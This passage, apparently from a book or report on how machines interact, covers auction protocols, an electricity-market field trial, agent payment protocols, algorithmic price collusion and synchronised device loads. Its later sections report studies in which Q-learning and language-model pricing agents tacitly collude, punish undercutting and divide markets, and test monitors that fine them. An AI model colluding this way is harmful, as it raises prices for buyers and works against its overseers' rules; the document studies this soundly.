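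- Mutual dependence means that what each machine does depends on what the other does. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, the published version of *Human-machine social systems*, applies the term "complex social systems" to networks of interdependent people and machines.
- Memory means that later exchanges build on earlier ones. Luhmann's connected communications and Bülbül's repeated interactions both need some form of it, and Maccarini finds a history in human relations.
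- Shared meaning is the condition that a message counts as the same thing for both parties, for instance as a promise. Weber, Searle and Luhmann disagree about what this takes.
- Human recognition means that people treat the exchange as a trade, an agreement or a relationship. Maccarini's argument depends on it, and so does Searle's if only people can accept a status.

Three pairs of machines meet these conditions to different degrees. The first pair is two thermostats in one room. One turns on a heater below 21 °C, and the other turns on an air conditioner above 20 °C. If the two appliances are about equally powerful, the temperature stays between 20 and 21 °C, and each appliance keeps running because the other does.

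The second pair is two trading programs. One offers a share at £50.10 and the other bids £50.00. The seller comes down by a penny each time the buyer goes up by one, and they meet at £50.05.

The third is the pair of language-model agents for the charger and the heat pump, which agree in writing to keep the charger off until 2:40.

| Condition | Two thermostats | Two trading programs | Two language-model agents |
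|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | Yes, through the air | Yes, through prices | Yes, through messages |
| Memory | None | Past prices, if the program stores them | The conversation, until somebody deletes it |
| Shared meaning | None | The exchange's rules fix what a bid means | The agents can question and clarify it, but whether they grasp it is in dispute |
| Human recognition | None, apart from a high bill | The owners, the exchange and the courts all treat the sale as binding | Only if the owners treat the agreement as one |

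*Human-machine social systems* requires only mutual influence for interaction to be social. The thermostats meet that standard but are excluded by all the other positions.

In one respect, the trading programs' interaction has a better claim to being social than the language-model agents'. The programs can't discuss what a bid means, but their sale transfers ownership because people accept the rules of the exchange. That makes the sale an institutional fact by Searle's standard, and Luhmann treated payments as the basic communications of the economy. The agents' agreement is much richer in content, but nobody outside the conversation may recognize it.

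### Two batteries that everyone has forgotten

The positions differ most sharply over cases where people are no longer involved. Suppose language-model agents run the batteries in two neighbouring houses. The agents lend each other power and keep a written record of what each has promised. At first the owners read the record and settle up every month. Then both families move abroad, automatic payments continue to cover the bills, and nobody looks at the record for three years.

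| Position | While the owners read the log | After everyone has forgotten it |
|---|---|---|
| Weber | Part of the owners' social action | Not social, unless the agents attach meaning to it themselves |
| Searle | A promise, if the owners accept it as one | Symbols without a promise |
| Luhmann | Communication | Doubtful, since no mind is involved |
| Menshikov and colleagues | Communication | Still communication |
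| Maccarini | Social, if the owners treat the agents as partners | Not social |
| Bülbül | An artificial social fact, if the pattern can shape other agents | No change |

The batteries may write exactly the same messages in both periods, so studying the log alone could not settle the disagreement. An experimenter could still learn something about shared meaning by checking, as with the charger that starts early, whether one battery treats the other's late delivery as a breach. Weber and Searle would reply that a battery could even demand compensation without being a subject.

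The condition of human recognition also creates a problem for the strong claim that machines can have institutions of their own. If machines' dealings are social only when people recognise them as social, then people help to sustain any institution that results, so it never belongs wholly to the machines. An institution that belonged only to machines would have to be social as Menshikov and colleagues or Bülbül define the word, or in Weber's sense if the agents turned out to be subjects.

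## How machines trade and share resources

The two forgotten batteries could settle their loans between themselves, but twenty devices sharing a cable that can't supply them all need a way to divide the power. The houses in Pitt and colleagues' simulation voted to ration it. Machines can also bid. The two basic designs for this are the contract net, in which one machine hands out a task, and the double auction, in which many machines buy and sell at a single price.

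### The contract net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers to divide up work without a central controller. The machine that hands out a task is the manager, and the machine that carries it out is the contractor. Suppose the charger needs 6 kilowatt-hours before morning, and batteries on the street could supply them more cheaply than the grid.

| Message | Sender | Contents |
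|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Charger | Task: supply 6 kilowatt-hours between 2 and 6 a.m. Who may bid: batteries on this street. What to state: the price. Deadline: 1 a.m. |
| Bid | Battery A | 90 cents |
| Bid | Battery B | 66 cents |
| Award | Charger | To battery B: 6 kilowatt-hours for 66 cents |

Each battery compares this announcement with any others it has received and, when it is free, bids on the one that suits it best. The charger ranks the bids as they arrive and can award the contract before the deadline if a bid is good enough. The roles last only as long as the task. If battery B runs short, it can in turn announce part of the job and become the manager for that part.

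Both sides can choose their partners, and for different reasons. Smith simulated a network for tracking vehicles in which sensors relied on more powerful computers to process their signals. Each sensor bid to the nearest computer, to avoid communication problems. The computers picked sensors that were well spread out and of different types.

The bids in that simulation listed positions and sensors, not prices. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, notes that the standard protocol doesn't specify how much to bid, and that a simple option is the marginal cost:

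c(existing tasks + new task) − c(existing tasks)

Here c is the machine's total cost for a set of tasks. Suppose battery B is already committed to supplying 4 kilowatt-hours to its own house, which will cost 40 cents to replace. Replacing 10 kilowatt-hours would cost 106 cents, because some of the power would cost more per kilowatt-hour. Battery B's marginal cost for the charger's 6 kilowatt-hours is therefore 106 − 40 = 66 cents.

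Smith's machines were all working on one problem, but machines with different owners might bid for every task and then carry out only the most profitable ones. In 1995 the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the protocol with a penalty, fixed in advance, that a contractor pays if it backs out. Crawford and Ostrom would call this penalty an "or else".

### Clearing a double auction by hand

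Suppose five devices send these bids and offers for the next hour.

| Device | Wants to | Kilowatts | Price limit, cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | Buy | 3 | At most 30 |
| Water heater | Buy | 2 | At most 22 |
| Charger | Buy | 7 | At most 12 |
| Solar panels | Sell | 4 | At least 5 |
| Battery | Sell | 3 | At least 18 |

The auction program sorts buyers from highest bid to lowest and sellers from lowest offer to highest. It then matches them one kilowatt at a time until the next buyer's bid is below the next seller's offer.

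| Kilowatt | Buyer's bid | Seller's offer | Trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | Heat pump, 30 | Solar panels, 5 | Yes |
| 4th | Water heater, 22 | Solar panels, 5 | Yes |
| 5th | Water heater, 22 | Battery, 18 | Yes |
| 6th and 7th | Charger, 12 | Battery, 18 | No |

The machines trade five kilowatts, all at 18 cents. That is the battery's minimum price, and since the battery still has 2 kilowatts left to sell at 18, no buyer has to pay more. The heat pump pays 12 cents less than its maximum, and the solar panels get 13 cents more than their minimum. Across all the trades, these differences total 96 cents for the hour, and no other division of the power would give a higher total.

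The charger waits, as it did when the heat pump signaled a forty-minute run, but this time it responds only to the price. It needs no convention about which device goes first and no information about the heat pump.

When several prices would work, the designer has to choose a rule for picking one. If a cloud cuts the solar panels' output to 2 kilowatts, the battery sells all 3 of its kilowatts, and any price from 18 to 22 cents would work. The program could then take the midpoint. The battery can also gain by overstating the lowest price it will accept. If it asked for 21 cents in full sun, it would still sell one kilowatt, and everybody would trade at 21 cents. With more sellers this would usually fail, because another battery would offer a lower price, unless the sellers colluded.

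The highest bidder also doesn't always have the greatest need. A device bids with its owner's money, so a rich household's hot tub can outbid a poor household's heater. Rationing, as in Pitt and colleagues' simulation, avoids this but may give electricity to a house that hardly needs it.

### Thermostats that bid every five minutes

The best-known field test of such an auction ran from early 2006 to March 2007, mostly on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, where a growing population was close to needing more electricity than the power lines could carry. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007), in *Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects*, describe how a government laboratory ran the test with local utilities. They trace their method to Smith's contract nets, although the market itself was a double auction.

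The trial recruited 112 homes. About a quarter had contracts with prices that changed every five minutes, and their thermostats bid for power. The rest paid a fixed price, paid a time-of-use tariff that charged more at set hours, or served as a control group. Five municipal water pumps and several generators also took part.

Owners chose a preferred temperature and a comfort setting from a list, and the software calculated the bids. For air conditioning, the formula was

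bid = P + kσ(T − T₀)/(T₁ − T₀)

P is the average price over the last 24 hours, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the price varied over that time. T is the room temperature, T₀ is the preferred temperature, and T₁ is the upper limit. The comfort setting determines T₁ and k. With a higher k, the thermostat raises its bid more as the room gets warmer.

Suppose the average price is 7.5 cents and σ is 2.5 cents. The owner prefers 22 °C, the limit is 26 °C and k is 2. With the room at 24 °C, the thermostat bids 7.5 + 2 × 2.5 × 2/4 = 10 cents. If the market clears at 9 cents, the software sets a new target of 23.2 °C and the air conditioner runs. If it clears at 11 cents, the target is 24.8 °C and the air conditioner stays off.

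Lights, refrigerators and everything else outside the project's control entered the auction with a bid of $9,999, so they always got power. Water heaters had no temperature reading to base a bid on, so they switched off at random, with a probability that rose as the price went further above average.

The households went on paying their usual electricity bills. The project also opened an account with real money for each participating household. For those on the five-minute contract, it deducted the cost of their power at the market's prices. Every quarter, the household kept what was left.

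### What the trial saved

The project limited how much power could come in from outside and changed this limit twice.

| Period | Limit | Change in peak load | Average cut in peak power drawn from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to September 2006 | 1,500 kW | About 5% higher | Not estimated |
| September to December 2006 | 500 kW | Up to 20% lower | 29.7% |
| December 2006 to March 2007 | 750 kW | About 5% lower | 19.0% |

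The figures in the last column are larger partly because they include power from local generators. Hammerstrom and colleagues couldn't explain the increase in the first period, when the limit was too high to matter. Over the year, the market kept imported power within the limit in all but one of more than 100,000 five-minute intervals.

These results come from real thermostats in real homes, but the homes and pumps were on different lines, which the software treated as one. Most of the generators that sold power were simulated. The team used the devices' bids to estimate what they would have used at the average price, and measured the reductions against that estimate.

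During the morning and evening peaks of the tightest weeks, homes on the time-of-use tariff, which needs no auction, used less power on average than homes whose thermostats bid. Hammerstrom and colleagues answer that bidding reduces demand only when the line is short of power, so an average over all peak hours hides much of the effect. That is plausible, but a utility that only wanted to lower average peak demand would have done better with the simpler tariff.

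Bidding also didn't save energy. In the tightest period, heating and cooling in the bidding homes used 14.2 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with an estimated 12.2 without the price changes. The thermostats couldn't predict prices, but they shifted much of their use to the early morning, when power was cheap, which warmed or cooled the homes in advance. The effect was stronger than the team had expected. Some comfort settings exaggerated it, and several residents complained that their homes were too warm in the middle of the night in winter.

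A much larger trial began in 2010. It used the same approach to coordinate demand across 11 utilities in five states, according to *A Compilation of Success Stories* from BPA, the federal agency that sells hydroelectric power in the region. The final results were modest. White (2015) reports that smart meters, automated controls and similar technologies can improve efficiency and "possibly reduce power costs", and that the project's leaders wanted more research before utilities adopted them nationwide.

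The large savings are still projections. Hammerstrom and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate by the research organisation RAND that smart technology could save $57 billion across the American grid over twenty years. Their own trial measured lower peak demand on a line that existed only in software, so it could not show that a utility had avoided building a real one.

### Whose account and whose permission

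In the Olympic Peninsula project, thermostats could buy only electricity, using money the project supplied. An AI agent that shops on the open web needs a more general way to pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* points out that payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. If an agent buys the wrong thing, it isn't clear whether the owner, the agent's developer, the shop or the payment company is responsible.

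Google announced AP2, a payment protocol for agents, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. AP2 leaves the account with the person and gives the agent a signed permission, called a mandate. Suppose a heat pump needs a new filter, and its owner will pay up to $40 but doesn't want to approve the purchase herself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the procedure for this kind of purchase.

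1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. The owner reads and approves them on a trusted screen, which must not run on a language model. The mandates name the agent's public key and should expire as soon as is practical.
2. The agent finds a filter for $36, and the shop signs the details of the order.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates for this particular order with its own secret key.
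4. The company that holds the owner's card details checks the payment mandate against her conditions and releases a payment credential.
5. The shop checks the order against her other conditions, and its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this order. The agent receives receipts for the order and the payment.

Ordinary program code must carry out the checks, so a persuasive message can't make the shop's software accept a $60 filter. Like AMELI, the protocol prevents breaches instead of punishing them. The mandates and receipts show what each party approved, but AP2 leaves it to others to handle disputes and decide who pays when something still goes wrong. It also doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

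The other main protocol, x402, is meant for very small payments, such as a tenth of a cent for one weather forecast. When the heat pump's agent requests the forecast, the server replies with the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required", and the payment terms. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer the money, usually in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays the transaction fee.

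With x402 alone, whoever holds a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and the ledger doesn't show who that is. An owner can limit the risk by keeping only a small sum, such as $20, in the agent's wallet. x402 can also be used with AP2, whose published sample code includes an agent that buys something under a mandate and pays through x402.

### How much machines actually buy

Many large companies have backed x402. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new foundation to oversee the protocol had begun work with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon Web Services and Stripe. The announcement includes no usage figures for the protocol.

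The payments can be counted because the ledger is public. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days of payments on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402, up to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. They then traced where the money came from and where it went.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
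|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: no link found | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. Another 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98 per cent of the money to the wallet that had funded it. Inflating the number of payments this way costs an operator very little because the facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues put the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000.

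Genuine trade between independent parties was worth an estimated $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments to services listed in x402's main public catalogue where no link was found between buyer and seller. It isn't a strict minimum, because some of those buyers and sellers may still be related. The upper figure includes all internal payments, some of which might be the bookkeeping of a company that holds wallets for real customers.

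Other evidence suggests a thin market. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Most payments ran from a group of wallets to one central recipient, and the busiest recipients had almost no payers in common. Ling and colleagues point out that ordinary billing can produce the same pattern. Either way, this isn't a market in which machines regularly buy from and sell to one another.

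Even the number of x402 payments is uncertain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the ledger does not distinguish them from other transfers authorised in the same way, so a count of all such transfers gives only an upper limit. Ling and colleagues narrowed their count to transfers submitted by 30 known facilitators. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) used 21 facilitators and counted 11.6 million payments on Base, worth $639,049. It also found about five times as many sellers as buyers, which would be odd in an ordinary market for cheap data. Neither count shows whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person started each payment.

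### How well agents shop

Payment records also can't show whether an agent bought the right thing. To study this, Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. The agents search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. The consumers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers can compare what the consumers gained with the best possible result.

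The best models came close to that result, but only when the search for sellers worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models were strongly biased towards the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

These gains and losses were measured on invented consumers, with models from 2025. The bias may be weaker in newer models, and a market's rules could also reduce it. In a double auction the order of arrival makes no difference, because the program sorts all the bids by price. Order also makes no difference in a contract net if the manager waits for the deadline, but Smith allowed the manager to accept the first satisfactory bid, which would again favour the fastest seller.

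### Planned markets and open ones

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether people planned them or they arose spontaneously, and by how permeable they are, meaning how much they and the human economy can affect each other. A useful sandbox cannot be completely sealed, because its value comes from what it does for people outside. The paper describes present trends as leading toward a spontaneous and highly permeable economy. It argues that people should set up safeguards in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for a person to supervise.

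The Olympic Peninsula market was planned and had little effect outside itself. A faulty thermostat could waste the money in its account and make a house uncomfortable, but it couldn't spend the owner's savings. Trade over x402 is closer to spontaneous. Companies designed the protocol, but nobody decided who would trade what, and its tokens are meant to be worth real dollars. If Ling and colleagues are right, though, much of the money has so far only been passed around and returned to where it started.

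The $40 limit in the owner's AP2 mandate makes the boundary less permeable, since it stops an agent's mistake from emptying her bank account. But the limit covers only her agent. If a cold forecast leads ten thousand agents to order heat-pump filters in the same minute, they can push up the price for everyone even if each stays within its budget.

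## Collusion and synchronised behaviour in machine markets

If two rival batteries in an auction both offer power at inflated prices, neither loses the sale to the other and the buyers pay more. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Machines can also push up a price or overload a cable without any strategy, by reacting to the same signal in the same way.

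### When high prices can last

Suppose two batteries, A and B, sell power to a street that needs 10 kilowatt-hours every evening. Each can supply up to 9 kilowatt-hours at a cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and offers it at either 30 or 25 cents. Buyers go to the cheaper battery first and split their purchases evenly if the prices are equal. The table gives each battery's profit for the evening in cents, with A's first.

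| | B asks 30 | B asks 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A asks 30 | 100, 100 | 20, 135 |
| A asks 25 | 135, 20 | 75, 75 |

If the batteries meet only once, each does better by asking 25, whatever the other does. But if they meet every evening, each can respond to what the other did before. In the simplest such strategy, called grim trigger, a battery asks 30 until the other asks 25, then asks 25 for ever.

Whether this keeps prices high depends on δ, the value today of a cent earned tomorrow. A battery that keeps to 30 cents earns 100 every evening, which is worth 100/(1 − δ) in total. A battery that undercuts earns 135 once and 75 every evening after that. High prices therefore last if

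100/(1 − δ) ≥ 135 + 75δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 35/60, or about 0.58. In general,

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

where D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit when both keep prices high, and N the profit when both compete. At δ = 0.9, keeping to 30 cents is worth 1,000 cents and undercutting 810. At δ = 0.5 the figures are 200 and 210, so the battery undercuts.

The speed of detection also matters. If battery B takes a week to notice the cut, A earns 135 for seven evenings, and the condition becomes δ⁷ ≥ 0.58, so δ has to be at least 0.93. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes lowers the minimum δ, because it leaves a seller almost no time to profit from a cut.

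The formula shows only that high prices can last. Two batteries that always ask 25 cents are also in a stable position, and the formula doesn't explain how sellers that exchange no messages would move from one price to the other.

### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would get there by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with an entry for every action in every situation. The entry estimates the total future profit from taking that action. After each period, the program updates one entry:

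new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit now + δ × best entry for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns. Suppose the entry for asking 30 cents, after an evening when the rival asked 25, is 1,000. The program and its rival both ask 30, and the program earns 100. If the best entry after an evening when the rival asked 30 is 1,100, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the entry rises to 0.85 × 1,000 + 0.15 × (100 + 0.95 × 1,100) ≈ 1,022.

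In the experiment, two programs each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last period's prices, so each program's table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs chose prices at random at first, and did so less and less often as the session went on. Each session ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100 per cent, the profit of a single monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the programs averaged between 70 and 90 per cent. The programs averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 sessions in the combination studied most closely.

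High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and let the other respond as it had learned to. In a typical case, the cost was 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and both programs had been charging 1.78. The other program cut its own price by 13 per cent, to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back over five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it.

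The response to small cuts is particularly telling. Both programs then went *below* the price of the original cut before they recovered, which a system that merely drifted back to its resting point would have no reason to do. Programs without memory, which couldn't punish anything, priced almost competitively. So did programs that gave little weight to the future, as the theory predicts. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain was only 16 per cent. (In this market the grim-trigger threshold is about 0.4.)

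### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to report their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

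No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers had to infer it. In an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain that they looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if two of the four changed within four weeks, which was true of about a fifth of stations. Because adopters may differ from non-adopters in other ways, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted.

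Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by roughly 15 per cent on average, and by almost 40 per cent in markets of two or three stations where all of them adopted pricing algorithms. Other sources give lower figures for these small markets, with 28 per cent for pairs of stations in an early working paper by Assad and her co-authors, and 30 per cent for markets of two or three in the notice for a 2024 talk by Ershov at MSI, a marketing research institute. These are all increases in the margin, not the price. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 40 per cent rise adds about 3 cents to what a driver pays.

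Where every station had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This could be punishment for undercutting, but ordinary price-matching would look much the same. The data also do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier might have used data from all of them to coordinate prices, without the programs needing to learn anything about one another.

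### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training that Q-learning programs require before they are useful. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested them in the same kind of market. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each saw up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could write plans for itself to read in the next period. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a machine.

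Both agents in a market received the same one of two prompts, each telling them to maximise long-run profit. The first prompt repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, while the second pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

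The written plans suggest a possible reason, since agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that the sentences influence the agents. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned price wars, and Fish and colleagues call concern about them only one contributing factor.

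GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that the results still hold with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Greater ability evidently hasn't made the agents more competitive, and there is no obvious reason why it should, since their instructions reward high prices.

### How far the results carry over

Slow learning is a serious objection to the Q-learning results. With average settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before then, and that firms can train programs in advance. But coordination learned with one partner transfers poorly to another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered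 to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to language models, which raised prices within 300 periods. They are more open to another objection, which also applied to the naming-game experiments. Their training text includes plenty of business advice against price wars, so two agents may keep prices high because both were trained on the same advice. Fish and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what in the training causes the behaviour. The cause makes little difference to a buyer, but it matters for judging whether the agents worked anything out between them.

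The markets are also simpler than real ones, which have more sellers, changing costs and customers who learn. The profit gain fell to 64 per cent with three Q-learning programs and to 56 per cent with four. When a competitor entered and left at random, the gain dropped below 60 per cent, and punishment became mild enough that undercutting was often profitable. These gains are still well above the competitive level. *Human-machine social systems* adds that in experiments on small markets, Q-learning programs were often more collusive than people.

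Whether pricing software colludes also depends on its design. *Institutional AI* cites proofs that some learning methods reach the competitive outcome in certain markets where firms choose quantities. With language models, one sentence in the instructions was enough to change prices substantially. Still, several common designs collude without being told to, and a firm that chooses software by profit has a reason to prefer them.

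### Is the punishment an enforced norm?

Pricing programs come closer to enforcing a rule of their own than the agents on the July 2026 message board did, because a program that cuts its price loses money when its rival responds.

The pattern between two Q-learning programs easily passes the first test, since the fall from 85 to 20 per cent with new partners shows that the arrangement was specific to the pair. It also passes the test of consequences, at least if one reads the rival's price cut as a response to a breach. The program that the researchers forced to cut its price seems to have adjusted to this response in advance, since it often set a low price in the following period too, before its rival had reacted.

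The pattern does badly on the tests of newcomers and survival. Neither program in the new pairs had an existing arrangement to teach the other, so they developed a different one. A fairer test would put an untrained program into a market with two or three experienced ones, leave them together, and then replace the experienced programs one at a time. The experiment with random entry only roughly approximates this, and random entry weakened collusion more than any other change the researchers tried.

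Even the punishment is hard to call a sanction in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, because there is no "must". Nothing in the market establishes 1.78 as the proper price. A program may cut its price after a rival's cut because doing so was profitable in the past, much as a driver brakes when the car in front brakes. The language models write sentences such as "avoid a price war", but they don't share them, because they write them in private files that the competitor never reads. It seems most accurate to describe the pattern as a shared strategy that the machines enforce. No person wrote that strategy, unlike most of the institutions that people built for machines.

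### A thousand heaters at two o'clock

Machines can cause similar harm without responding to one another. Suppose a town has 1,000 water heaters that draw 2 kilowatts each, and each runs for a quarter of the time. If they switch on independently, about 250 run at once and the load is about 500 kilowatts. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 13.7 heaters, or 27 kilowatts, so the load will almost never exceed 600 kilowatts.

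Now suppose the price of electricity drops at 2 a.m. and every heater is set to wait for it. Waiting is a sensible strategy for each heater because it lowers the owner's bill, but all of them start together, and the load jumps to 2,000 kilowatts, four times the usual level. If the price follows demand closely, it may then rise enough to switch them all off again. This is the same on-and-off switching as with the charger and the battery in the afternoon, but across a whole town.

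Smart thermostats can synchronise their behaviour without a price signal. Many lower the temperature at night to save energy and raise it again before people get up. In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), Zachary Lee and K. Max Zhang of Cornell University combined the schedules of real users with a model of electrically heated homes in New York State. They found that the simultaneous warming-up increased the daily peak in heating demand by nearly 50 per cent. The warming-up also came early in the morning, when solar panels produce little.

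This result comes from a model of a future in which far more homes have electric heating, but the schedules were real. Learning and communication aren't needed to explain why they were similar. Many were factory settings, and the others were similar because people get up at about the same time.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, trading itself is often the signal that machines share. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. The staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

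According to the regulators, the trouble started at 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous about Greek debt. A large investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows an index of 500 large American companies. The fund's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

High-speed trading firms bought many of the first contracts. Their programs rarely hold many contracts for long, so they soon resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program sold in proportion to trading volume, whether or not that volume reflected real demand. If 10,000 contracts were traded in a minute, for example, the program would sell 900. If the fast traders then passed the same contracts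 back and forth until trading reached 50,000 a minute, it would sell 4,500, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

As prices fell, many other firms' systems paused automatically, and buyers became scarce. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier.

CME Group, which runs the market for E-Minis, disputed the emphasis on the fund, saying that the fund's orders were a small part of the trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to related offences. These accounts disagree about what set off the fall, but they are compatible with the regulators' description of how it grew, in which each program followed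 a reasonable rule and the rules made one another's effects worse.

### Delays, differences and halts

Random delays are the simplest way to stagger the heaters, but they have to be spread over a long enough period. If each heater needs half an hour of power and starts at a random moment in the W minutes after 2 a.m., the peak load is 2,000 × 30/W kilowatts, or 2,000 if W is less than 30.

| Longest delay | Peak load |
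|---|---|
| None | 2,000 kW |
| 30 minutes | 2,000 kW |
| 1 hour | 1,000 kW |
| 2 hours | 500 kW |

Spreading the heaters' start times over half an hour makes the load rise more gradually, but it doesn't lower the peak, because the first heater is still running when the last one starts. Since 2022, regulations in Great Britain have required most new home car chargers to add a random delay, of up to ten minutes by default. If 1,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts respond to the same price, all of them will be running after ten minutes. But the load rises by about 12 kilowatts a second instead of 7,000 kilowatts at once, which gives power stations time to respond.

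Varied software can also spread the load. If five makes of heater start half an hour apart, the peak is 400 kilowatts. But a tariff that drops at 2 a.m. gives every maker the same reason to choose that time. Variety doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when firms used different pricing algorithms, and *Institutional AI* found that pairs of different models divided up markets about as much as pairs of the same model.

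Trading halts give people and programs time to reassess, but they can cause trouble when many markets halt together. In 2010 an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45 p.m., and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover, though nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. American regulators afterwards introduced halts for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, when prices again fell sharply, SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder to value funds that held the halted shares.

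### Fines for colluding agents

None of these measures deals with sellers that profit from coordination. *Institutional AI* reports an experiment with explicit rules and penalties in a market where two firms decide each round how much to make of two goods. The experiment is based on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model firms divided the market by each making mostly one good. With that study's figures, the price of a good is 100 minus half the total quantity, and each firm can make one good for 40 and the other for 50.

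If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, the price is 63.3 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper good and supplies 60 units, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Dividing the market is therefore worth 356 a round to each firm. *Institutional AI* gives the condition for deterring this as

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the gain from colluding. The fines in the experiment started at 35 per cent of a round's profit, here 630, so they would deter the firms only if p were at least 356/630, or 57 per cent. Repeat offenders paid 75 and then 100 per cent, for which 26 and 20 per cent would be enough.

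The researchers compared three versions of the market. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, one program monitored the market for signs that the firms had divided it, and another issued warnings, fines and suspensions according to a public list of rules. The rules used an extended form of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, including the "or else". The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model or two different ones. Each version had 90 runs.

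| Version | Runs with severe collusion | Average level of collusion (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

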